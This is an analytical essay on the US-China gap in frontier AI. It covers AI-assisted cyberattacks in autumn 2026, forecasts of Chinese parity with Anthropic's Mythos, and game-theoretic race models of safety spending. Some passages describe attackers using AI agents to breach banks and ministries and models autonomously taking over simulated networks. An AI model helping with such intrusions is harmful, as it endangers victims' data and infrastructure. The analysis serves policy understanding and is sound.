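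Intelligence services also keep undisclosed flaws for their own use. The United States has a formal process for deciding which ones to keep and which to report to the software's maker, and the NSA kept the flaw behind EternalBlue. When Glasswing's partners repair a flaw, it may be one that American or Chinese intelligence services were keeping for their own use.

China also learns of flaws through a regulation that, since September 2021, has required makers of network products in China to report vulnerabilities in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The regulation also forbids people to share undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how these vulnerability reports reach bodies that work with the Ministry of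 State Security. If a fix takes two weeks and the state's hackers learn of the flaw after two days, they have 12 days to use it before the fix is ready.

Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably explained why Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws, but outsiders can't trace individual attacks to reports made under it. The rule requires makers to report flaws in their own products and only encourages others to report what they find, so it doesn't clearly oblige Z.ai to hand over the more than 2,400 flaws it says its models found in other people's software.

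Secret models are the hardest to assess, because published estimates of the lag leave them out. Researchers have mostly caught Chinese state groups using publicly available models. Lee cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which saw state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open-source models for reconnaissance and malicious software. The security company Deepwatch describes suspected Chinese state hackers who combined DeepSeek V4 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands on a computer. These groups may have no better models, or they may be saving better ones for targets where researchers are less likely to notice.

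### The attacks of autumn 2026

Reports of AI-assisted attacks rose soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models.

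Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose from fewer than seven to about 52, though it is not known how many involved AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

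The timing fits the idea that GLM-5.3 closed the window, but other things also changed in 2026. A Chinese security engineer published ARTEX, a free program that uses a model such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek to automate attacks. It is meant for learning and testing, according to its web page, but attackers used it in the two best-documented campaigns of the autumn, mainly with DeepSeek.

The first campaign had targeted at least nine South Korean banks since late September (Claims Journal, *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent*, 2026). The breaches exposed the data of at least 68,000 people (Smalley, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee called the case "an early warning" and linked it to a Chinese tool and a DeepSeek model.

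CrowdStrike's findings support that link, but they also show that the attacker used American products. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and added GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI, through Claude Code. CrowdStrike suspects a 26-year-old in Guangdong who wanted money, and has not linked the attacks to any known group. The suspect also asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data.

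The breaches show that one person could quickly attack many banks with a cheap model that was not among the best. The American lead didn't protect the banks, because the attacker didn't need the abilities that only the leading models had. But the breaches aren't evidence of a Chinese national advantage. The suspect apparently worked for profit, and someone in any other country could have used the same tools. Nobody has shown how far the attacker would have got without AI, or with American models alone.

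The second campaign is better evidence that a state benefited. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to a China-linked group that used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations and broke deeply into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). No government or victim had publicly confirmed the attribution. If it is correct, AI helped Chinese spies attack more targets at once even though the models they used were months behind the American ones, so a longer American lead would not have removed that help.

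### Basic security as the alternative

Some security experts conclude that good basic precautions matter more than which country leads. The National Cyber Security Centre found that the autumn attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not a new kind of attack. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

Anthropic gives similar advice, although it has argued for a longer American lead. It tells organisations to tighten default settings, require more than a password to log in and keep thorough records of network activity. These measures can stop an attack even if the patch for a flaw comes too late. They also help against a state group that has stolen passwords, a threat that a lead in finding flaws does not reduce.

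The weakness of this view is that organisations have had the same advice for years and many still don't follow it. A few more months make little difference to those organisations unless they use the time. A bank that puts off basic improvements until an open-weight model catches up will be no safer after seven months than after four.

Basic security may also become less effective as models improve. OpenAI's Astra models have already broken into UK AISI's hardest range, which had strong controls but no security team watching it. A company that relies only on good settings and quick updates has reason to add monitoring before an open-weight model can do the same. Hiring and training people to respond to alarms can take months, so a lead may be worth more for that work than it was for repairing open-source software in 2026.

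## Forecasts of when China will catch up

People who predict that China will "catch up" may mean that a Chinese model will match one particular American model, match the best American model of the day, or beat every American model. Most public forecasts in 2026 were about when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview. These forecasts can come true even if the United States stays as far ahead as before, because American companies keep releasing better models.

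*Before parity*, an essay published in China Books Review in spring 2026, urged Washington to use a "narrow window" before China matches the United States. Its only figure for the length of that window was an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Chinese and open-source developers would replicate Mythos within six to 12 months. That estimate was about one model, and replicating it would bring China level with the United States only if American companies stopped improving their own models in the meantime.

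### Who predicted a Chinese Mythos, and on what evidence

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in a Financial Times opinion article, *China's own Mythos is coming*, that China was about seven months behind, perhaps slightly more. He concluded that the United States had seven months to secure its digital infrastructure. The estimate measures a past lag, so it works as a deadline only if both countries keep improving at the same steady pace.

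McGuire, who had worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, argued for stopping all sales of AI chips to China, ending its access to rented chips and blocking its use of American models. He predicted that these steps could extend the lead to 18 months or more, but he gave no calculation. Nobody can test this forecast yet, because the Commerce Department's November rule on rented chips adopted only part of his programme and some H200 sales remained legal. DeepSeek's researchers expected a lag of only nine months if they lost all access to distillation, though that scenario still allowed them to use foreign chips.

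Amodei repeated his estimate on 5 May, when he said that banks and other organisations had six to 12 months to fix their software before Chinese models equalled Mythos, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. He knew better than any outsider what building Mythos had required, but he also runs a company that sells closed models and competes with Chinese open-weight ones. In July he rejected accusations that Anthropic wanted to shield its business from that competition and said he had "never advocated" a ban on open weights, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). If commercial interest had shaped his forecast, we would expect it to make China look closer than it was, but on exploits he made China look further away.

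Jie Tang, the Z.ai co-founder, made his prediction in a reply to Elon Musk on X, two months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. He presumably knew what the company was training, but he also had an incentive to impress customers and investors.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put China 3 to 12 months behind the United States, according to a Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent estimated 3 to 6 months in the spring, China Services Info reported. Both estimates describe the present lag and don't forecast when China will catch up.

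CNAS's one prediction about hacking was that Chinese models might be able to do some moderately complex work without human help at some point in 2026. On a set of exercises called CyBench, Chinese models such as GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking could do straightforward tasks but needed human guidance for complex exploits with several steps. OpenAI's GPT-5 could already do some moderately complex work alone, of a kind that usually takes an operator of intermediate skill. CNAS wanted the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, a proposal that is easier to defend if Chinese models are close to that level.

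scaling01 was the only one of these forecasters to show a full calculation. The blogger's central date for a Chinese model to reach Mythos Preview's general score was 7 March 2027, with a 90% band from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Moonshot's own trend reached the score on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai's on 31 December.

| Forecaster | What a Chinese model would do | When |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, spring 2026 | Equal Mythos Preview | About November 2026 |
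| Amodei, May 2026 | Equal Mythos | November 2026 to May 2027 |
| Tang, June 2026 | Equal "Mythos" | By the end of 2026 |
| CNAS, 2026 | Do moderately complex hacking alone | During 2026 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Reach Mythos Preview's general score | December 2026 to June 2027 |

### How the forecasts have turned out

McGuire, Amodei and Tang did not specify a test for whether China has caught up, so whether their forecasts were right depends on which skill is measured. The next table shows the time from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 to the announcement of the first Chinese model that came close to it.

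| Skill | Chinese model | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 | 2 to 4 months |
| Building exploits | GLM-5.3 | 4 months |
| Attacking whole networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 6½ months |

The result for finding flaws has the weakest evidence because it relies on a narrow comparison by one software company and on CyberGym, a test that has become too easy to distinguish between good models. The result for networks is indirect because UK AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 rather than Mythos Preview.

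McGuire's forecast of seven months was almost exactly right for network attacks and nearly three months too long for exploits. Amodei's earliest date, counted from his statement in May, was 5 November, about ten weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. A bank that took "six months" as its deadline for repairs would have been too late for exploit writing, the skill that first made Mythos Preview alarming.

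GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57%, in different setups. Under a stricter standard that requires an equal score in the same setup, nobody has yet shown a match on exploits, and Amodei's forecast remains open until May 2027. That standard suits the forecasters, but a three-point difference does little to protect anyone whose software has a known flaw.

Tang's forecast has already come true if he meant Mythos Preview and near-equality counts. If he meant Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in the same month, the forecast has come true for network attacks because of his competitor Moonshot. It has not yet come true for exploits, where GLM-5.3 was more than 20 points behind the public version of Mythos 5. No published test shows a Chinese model matching Mythos 5.2, the version available in December.

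CNAS's threshold was lower, and Chinese models passed it by July at the latest, when Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network without human help in one of ten attempts.

On scaling01's forecast there is no verdict yet, as the central date is still three months away.

In July, writers at ChinaTalk forecast what would happen once a Chinese company had a model as good as Mythos. Three of them put the chance that the company would simply release it, with little interference from Beijing, at 20%, 35% and 45%. Two of the three thought it most likely that ministries and trusted companies would get the model first, and the third thought the two outcomes equally likely. A fourth writer put the chance that the state would keep the model secret at 45%.

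Z.ai then published GLM-5.3 within weeks of announcing it, which so far points to the outcome that none of the three writers thought more likely than not. Their forecasts also covered future models, and Beijing could still restrict one. If the fourth writer is right about a secret model, outsiders may never be able to confirm it.

### Forecasts of a level or reversed race

Few people have publicly forecast when a Chinese model will equal the best American model of the day. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus comes close. *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) asks how many months the United States will lead by on several tests on 1 January 2027. An answer of zero would mean that some other country had caught up. But the question covers the rest of the world rather than China specifically, and only 11 people had made forecasts, too few to treat their median as a reliable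 crowd forecast.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for scenarios about the arrival of superhuman AI, assumed in an earlier scenario that the United States would have five times China's computing power but that China would be only three to six months behind. It expected the gap to be this small because China would concentrate its chips. Google, probably the American company with the most chips, had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI had 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and puts 10% of the world's total into one national project.

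China's chips are still spread over many competing companies, yet the lag in 2026 was only a little longer than the scenario assumed. Something other than pooling chips must have kept Chinese companies close to US ones. If Beijing did pool the chips, the lag might shrink further, but a single project would also end the competition and sharing that have helped Chinese companies so far.

Predictions that China will overtake the United States often concern leaderboards. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* includes a prediction that a Chinese lab will take first place on a major leaderboard, such as Arena or the Artificial Analysis index. In late November and early December 2026, no Chinese model was in the top ten on either. Kimi K3 had led a ranking for web pages in July, so the prediction could already count as correct on a loose reading.

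Forecasts based on the same set of models can also reach opposite conclusions, depending on the scale used to score the models. On the Artificial Analysis index, trend lines drawn by the blogger scaling01 showed Moonshot passing Anthropic in February 2027 and China passing the United States late that year. On Epoch AI's scale, the two countries' lines never crossed. scaling01 trusted Epoch AI's scale more, because it takes account of how hard each test is, and concluded that China was not on course to catch up. Moonshot now looks very unlikely to pass Anthropic in February. In December its best model was 18 points behind Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis index, although changes to the index since July make the comparison rough.

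In 2025 Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, forecast more cautiously that China was unlikely to "sustainably surpass" the United States on the timeline Beijing wanted, but that Chinese models might be better at times or in some fields. China's 2017 AI plan set 2030 as the year for world leadership, so it is too early to judge the main forecast. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its general capability scale since 2023 has been American. Kimi K3 briefly ranked first at building web pages, which fits the forecast that Chinese models might sometimes lead in particular fields.

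### How a constant lag can hide a growing distance

Forecasters who expect the lag to stay at, say, eight months may still expect the American lead to become more important. The reason is a simple product:

distance in ability = rate of progress × lag

The best American models gained about 460 points on CAISI's scale in the eight months before May 2026, or 57.5 points a month. Every 400 points on that scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so the leader's odds on any given task are about 14 times those of a country eight months behind.

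If both countries improved twice as fast and the lag stayed at eight months, the distance would be 920 points, and the leader's odds would be about 200 times as high (10^(920/400) ≈ 200). The table shows the effect on individual tasks.

| American model's chance of success | Chinese model's chance, 460 points behind | Chinese model's chance, 920 points behind |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88% | 33% |
| 90% | 39% | 4% |
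| 50% | 7% | 0.5% |

A follower 460 points behind the leader can do most of the tasks the leader does reliably, but one 920 points behind fails at two-thirds of them. If the leader's rate of progress doubled, China would have to cut its lag to four months to stay 460 points behind, and the press would then report that the gap had halved.

If American progress slowed to half its pace and the lag did not change, the distance would fall to 230 points and the odds ratio to about four. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore think people should ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which the current lag in months does not show.

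Measuring capability by task length gives the same result. scaling01 cites an estimate that the length of software tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every four months, where length is the time a person would need. An eight-month lag is two doublings, so when the best Chinese model can handle a two-hour task, the best American one can handle an eight-hour task. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would be four doublings, and the American model could handle a 32-hour task.

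The lag in months is also slow to reflect a change in pace. Suppose the pace of American progress doubles tomorrow and China's stays the same. For the next eight months, Chinese models, still improving at the old pace, will pass through levels that American models reached before the change. Testers will therefore keep reporting a lag of eight months while the distance grows from 460 to 920 points. After that, the lag will grow by about half a month every month.

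### Whether American progress has sped up

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that may show such an acceleration. They are the losses of 13 of the company's base models, which are models that have finished the first large stage of training but not post-training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

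American models are not necessarily gaining ability seven times as fast, because a model's capability can improve without a matching change in its loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The difference came mostly from o3 having much more reinforcement learning, the practice with rewards that makes up much of post-training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about what loss omits in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his own company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's.

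The break may also be a recovery rather than a lasting change of pace. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its base models for two years, then released two years of accumulated research at once in a model code-named Spud, around March. If so, the loss fell quickly because OpenAI was catching up, and the pace will slow once the backlog is used up. The next few base models should show which explanation is right.

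Measures of ability have accelerated before, though by less. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that the frontier on Epoch AI's scale began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling in late 2025. The blogger thinks each company sped up once, for the same reason, so the frontier as a whole is not moving four times as fast as before. Epoch AI found the earlier acceleration on other measures but not on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

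It is therefore realistic that ability could improve twice as fast, as in the worked example, but there is little support for a sevenfold pace. OpenAI's figures also don't show whether Chinese base models have accelerated too. If American ability did begin to rise faster in February, Chinese models four to eight months behind would have reached the same point between June and October. December was probably too early for the measured lag to show whether they had kept up.

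### The case that China will overtake

Chinese companies must improve faster than American ones for a long time to overtake them. To close a 460-point gap in two years, they would have to gain about 19 points a month more than the Americans, a rate of improvement a third faster. In *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, tomwong001 compared the two countries' models on a chart and found that the lines had similar slopes but started at different times. scaling01's figures for individual companies are slightly more encouraging for China. Z.ai was gaining 16.2 points a year on Epoch AI's scale, ahead of OpenAI's 14.3 but behind Anthropic's 25.

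People who expect China to overtake the United States usually point to advantages that might matter more later than they do now, most obviously energy. China has added 1,100 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2022, nearly the size of the American grid, and its industrial electricity costs about half what large American firms pay, according to Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?*. China's data centres total a little over 24 gigawatts. Even though solar and wind farms often run below capacity, China could power far more AI chips than it has.

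Electricity is of little use without chips, and Aberdeen puts China's chip industry five to seven years behind. The argument from electricity holds only if Huawei and its suppliers close much of that gap or the United States sells China the chips. Epoch AI projects low output of Huawei chips with Chinese-made memory through 2028, so China is very unlikely to overtake the United States before 2029 using domestic chips. If American companies ran short of power first, the lower efficiency of Chinese chips would matter less, because China would have the electricity to run more of them.

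The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford figures in Fortune (2026), and China has made most of its progress in that period. But the same figures show that the United States still has by far the most AI researchers and that more arrive than leave. The smaller inflow will erode the American lead in talent over many years rather than reverse it in one or two.

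China could also slow the United States down. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China's hold on raw materials, magnets and batteries. Restricting supplies of these would most directly hurt robots and other intelligent devices, while the effect on frontier models is less clear.

China may not be aiming for first place. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted AI to strengthen industry, health care and government services, and were not trying to build AI that matches people at most tasks. A country with that aim could be content to stay a few months behind in the best models and ahead in using AI. But Chinese company leaders have larger ambitions, so Chan's description may fit the government better than the companies.

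If a Chinese model were the first in the world to complete a hard hacking test with secret tasks, and no American model did better for several months, that would be better evidence that China had overtaken the United States than a single first place on a leaderboard. Before that, the gap in scores should narrow over several releases, and a Chinese company should train a much larger base model on domestic chips on schedule.

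### The case that the American lead will grow

The opposing argument is based on chips. In a paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and the main American advantage, but concedes that Chinese models are not far behind. The company has long lobbied for export controls, but independent estimates of chip production support its claim about the size of the advantage.

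AI could make that advantage matter more. As models learn to do research, a company can use its chips to run thousands of agents that write code, test ideas and improve the next model. Having more chips lets it run more agents, and better models make each agent more productive. METR found in November that the relevant abilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist expects that AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

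If this happens in both countries with the same delay, the lag in months will stay constant and the distance will grow, as in the table above. If Chinese companies have too few chips to automate research on the same scale, the lag will grow too.

Chinese companies are also trying to automate AI research. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Chinese companies can also study published American methods, and copying a method takes fewer experiments than discovering it. The acceleration in American models may have little to do with automated research, as nostalgebraist suspects.

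American companies might also choose to slow down. In November Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates for the AI Futures Project that such a rule, applied from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The estimate is very uncertain, but if China doesn't wait as well, a two-month delay would use up a substantial part of an American lead of four to eight months.

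UK AISI's hardest cyber range can help test whether the American lead is growing. GPT-6 Astra, which completed the range in every finished run, was in use by late October 2026. If open-weight models keep to their lag of four to seven months, one of them should be able to do the same by about May 2027. If no Chinese model, open or closed, can do it by the end of 2027, the lag in this skill will have at least doubled. An early Chinese success would be evidence against a growing lead in months, but the gap in capability could still have grown, because American models might by then be attacking networks with active defenders.

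## What race models predict about spending on safety

A company well ahead of its rivals can hold back an AI model to make it safer and still release it first, while one only just ahead may lose its lead by waiting. Researchers have built mathematical models of this choice to work out when competition leads people to neglect safety. These models show what must be true for a company to use its lead to improve safety, though they can't predict what a particular company will do. Most of them concern a disaster that would hurt everyone, such as people losing control of an AI system, rather than ordinary hacking.

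### How a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

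A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work safely with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If the follower stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower expects s(1 − e). The two options are equally good for the follower when

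s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as e. If it took more precautions than this, the follower would gain by taking fewer and overtaking it, and if it took fewer, it would run an unnecessary risk.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
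| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In this model, a leader that loses half its lead also halves its safety, so a narrowing gap is dangerous even if the leader still wins. Hostile talk that doubles enmity does the same damage. Halving enmity doubles the leader's safety, unless it is already taking every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's enters the calculation. In a race that the United States leads, the more China fears an American victory, the less caution American companies can take and still win. An American official who promises dominance may therefore make the American lead less useful for safety. Companies can raise Chinese fears too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game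 Go. The researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

The model measures the lead (Δ) in units of score, but we can convert it to months. Full precautions lower the leader's score by one unit, so a lead of 0.5 covers half the delay they would cause. If they delayed an AI model by a year, the recent Chinese lag of four to eight months would give a Δ of about 0.33 to 0.67. With full enmity, the chance of disaster would be about 67% for a four-month lag and 33% for an eight-month lag. If full precautions took only three months, the leader could take all of them and stay ahead. Nobody knows how long they would really take, so an estimate of the gap isn't enough to tell whether the leader has enough time.

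### Whether it is safer not to know the gap

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which teams know different amounts about one another. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are drawn at random:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 3 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 0% | 0% |
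| Their own capability | 15% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 30% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, any close race is dangerous, even one between two strong teams, so public knowledge doubles the risk in the middle column. In the last column, where the teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more compared with skill, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

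This result is an average over many possible races, so although it seems to count against publishing estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models, a single estimate can either calm people or alarm them. A credible finding that China is eight months behind gives American companies room for caution, while a finding of parity pushes both sides to hurry. If testers stopped publishing, companies and governments would still have rumours and boasts to rely on, which could be worse than accurate figures.

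*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck to the model, so the state with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. How much more likely depends on a number called decisiveness, m. With a score 0.2 higher than its rival's, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then improves the chance of winning much more. In the example the paper plots, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above about 6.

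Emery-Xu and colleagues find historical cases in which revealing capabilities could have slowed a race and in which it intensified one. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged American fears of a missile gap by exaggerating his country's missile production, hoping that the United States would give up the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented the American build-up by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. The launch of Sputnik intensified the race by publicly showing that the two countries were close, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later.

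It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. If followers can soon copy the leader, as they have so far, a lead of a few months probably matters little, and accurate estimates of the gap should make the race safer. If the first company to automate AI research gained a lasting advantage, the race would be more decisive, and reporting that the two countries are nearly level would be more dangerous.

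Openness can also help firms hold back in a race that goes on for years. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time in response to each other. Each may hold back because it expects the other to speed up if it doesn't. This restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its newest capabilities until release, because it can build a large lead before its rival notices. Public tests don't solve this problem, because they mainly cover released models. Racing also tends to promote secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, so competitors may struggle to watch each other when they most need to.

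### How cheaper safety can increase risk

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, anything that makes precautions easier to take reduces the danger. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that making a risky technology somewhat safer doesn't always reduce the danger, because a state that had avoided the technology may then decide to use it. They call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster after fitting better brakes.

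In a simplified example, a state can use either a cautious version of a technology or a more powerful one. Its payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −0.5 if it loses to its rival, and 0 if it wins.

| Version | Wins | Loses | Disaster | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 58% | 2% | 0.31 |
| Powerful, before safety research | 60% | 15% | 25% | 0.325 |
| Powerful, after safety research | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.275 |

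At first the cautious version is the better choice, so the state chooses it and runs a 2% risk of disaster. Researchers then cut the risk of the powerful version from 25% to 15%. This makes the powerful version the better choice, so the state switches and its risk rises from 2% to 15%, although the technology has become safer. If the researchers had cut the risk to 1%, the state would still have switched, but everyone would have been safer than before.

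The effect depends on whether the state was already using the powerful version. If the harm from losing were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the state would have used that version from the start, and the same research would simply have cut its risk from 25% to 15%. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when competitors are still holding back. An AI company with better filters might release a model it would otherwise have withheld. That could still be worthwhile, since the model may do a lot of good, but the company would have given up some of the extra safety for speed.

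Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about close races. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, the follower gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand. Catching up removes its need to gamble, so the shared risk falls. By this reasoning, a policy that keeps China a few months behind could make the race more dangerous if Beijing is desperate not to lose and Chinese companies are good enough to have a chance.

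In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager suggest a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When winning is very valuable, whether the bargain works depends on the size of the gap between leader and follower.

### Races with more than two competitors

When there are several teams, Δ is the distance between the leader and the second-best team, whichever country that team is in. In early December, OpenAI's best model was far closer to Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis index than any Chinese model was. An American company that slows down will therefore fall behind another American company long before it falls behind a Chinese one. In this race model, the lead over China increases safety only if the leading American companies slow down together.

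In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race in which each company divides its resources between speed and safety. The more companies there are, the larger the share each one gives to speed. Above a certain number, companies keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

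How companies use extra resources depends on how many companies there are. When there are few, more resources for each can reduce the risk of catastrophe because they can do more safety work, but when there are many, more resources increase the risk. Chip controls could therefore help or harm safety, because a company with fewer chips develops AI more slowly but may also cut its safety research.

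Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled how much competition among three companies might matter between the time AI can automate the engineering of AI models and the time it outperforms human experts in every field. If the companies race, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common limit on the computing power they use to develop stronger models, it lasts 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the results illustrate how racing can increase the danger but don't estimate the actual danger.

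In the model, companies race because each wants the prize for arriving first and bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Gan found that requiring every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% would cut the chance of catastrophe only to 54%, because they would still be racing. A common limit on speed would achieve much more than one company slowing to the same pace alone, because that company's rivals would slow down only part of the way.

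The most surprising remedy in this model is for every company to publish all its discoveries immediately. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Chinese companies that publish their models' weights are still far from this, because they publish with a delay and keep some of their research private.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. A disaster can be much worse than a rival's victory in this model, whereas in Armstrong's the two can be equally bad. If both governments fear a disaster enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they fear it less, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, and if they fear it less still, both race. Racing is most likely when the two countries are nearly level.

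Between these cases, the leader may pause while the follower keeps racing, because the follower sees a small chance to overtake. Opponents of an American pause fear this outcome. Roussel and colleagues find that it can happen even when pausing is in the leader's own interest, so if China kept racing, that wouldn't prove the United States had been wrong to pause.

### Whether safety really slows a company down

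Most of these models assume that anything spent on safety is lost to progress. One objection is that customers avoid unsafe products, which *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes in its model. Companies share the market in proportion to their speed, but a company that skips precautions may be found out and earn nothing. If skipping them makes a company twice as fast as its careful rival, it gets two-thirds of the market instead of half, and a 25% chance of being found out cancels that gain (0.75 × 2/3 = 1/2). If there is also a large prize for finishing first, the chance of being found out has to be higher to cancel the gain.

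Competition for customers encourages companies to prevent failures that customers can see, such as a programming assistant that deletes files. It does less to prevent rare disasters, because a company can sell a dangerous model for years before anything goes wrong. Customers may even prefer a model with fewer safeguards if it refuses fewer of their requests.

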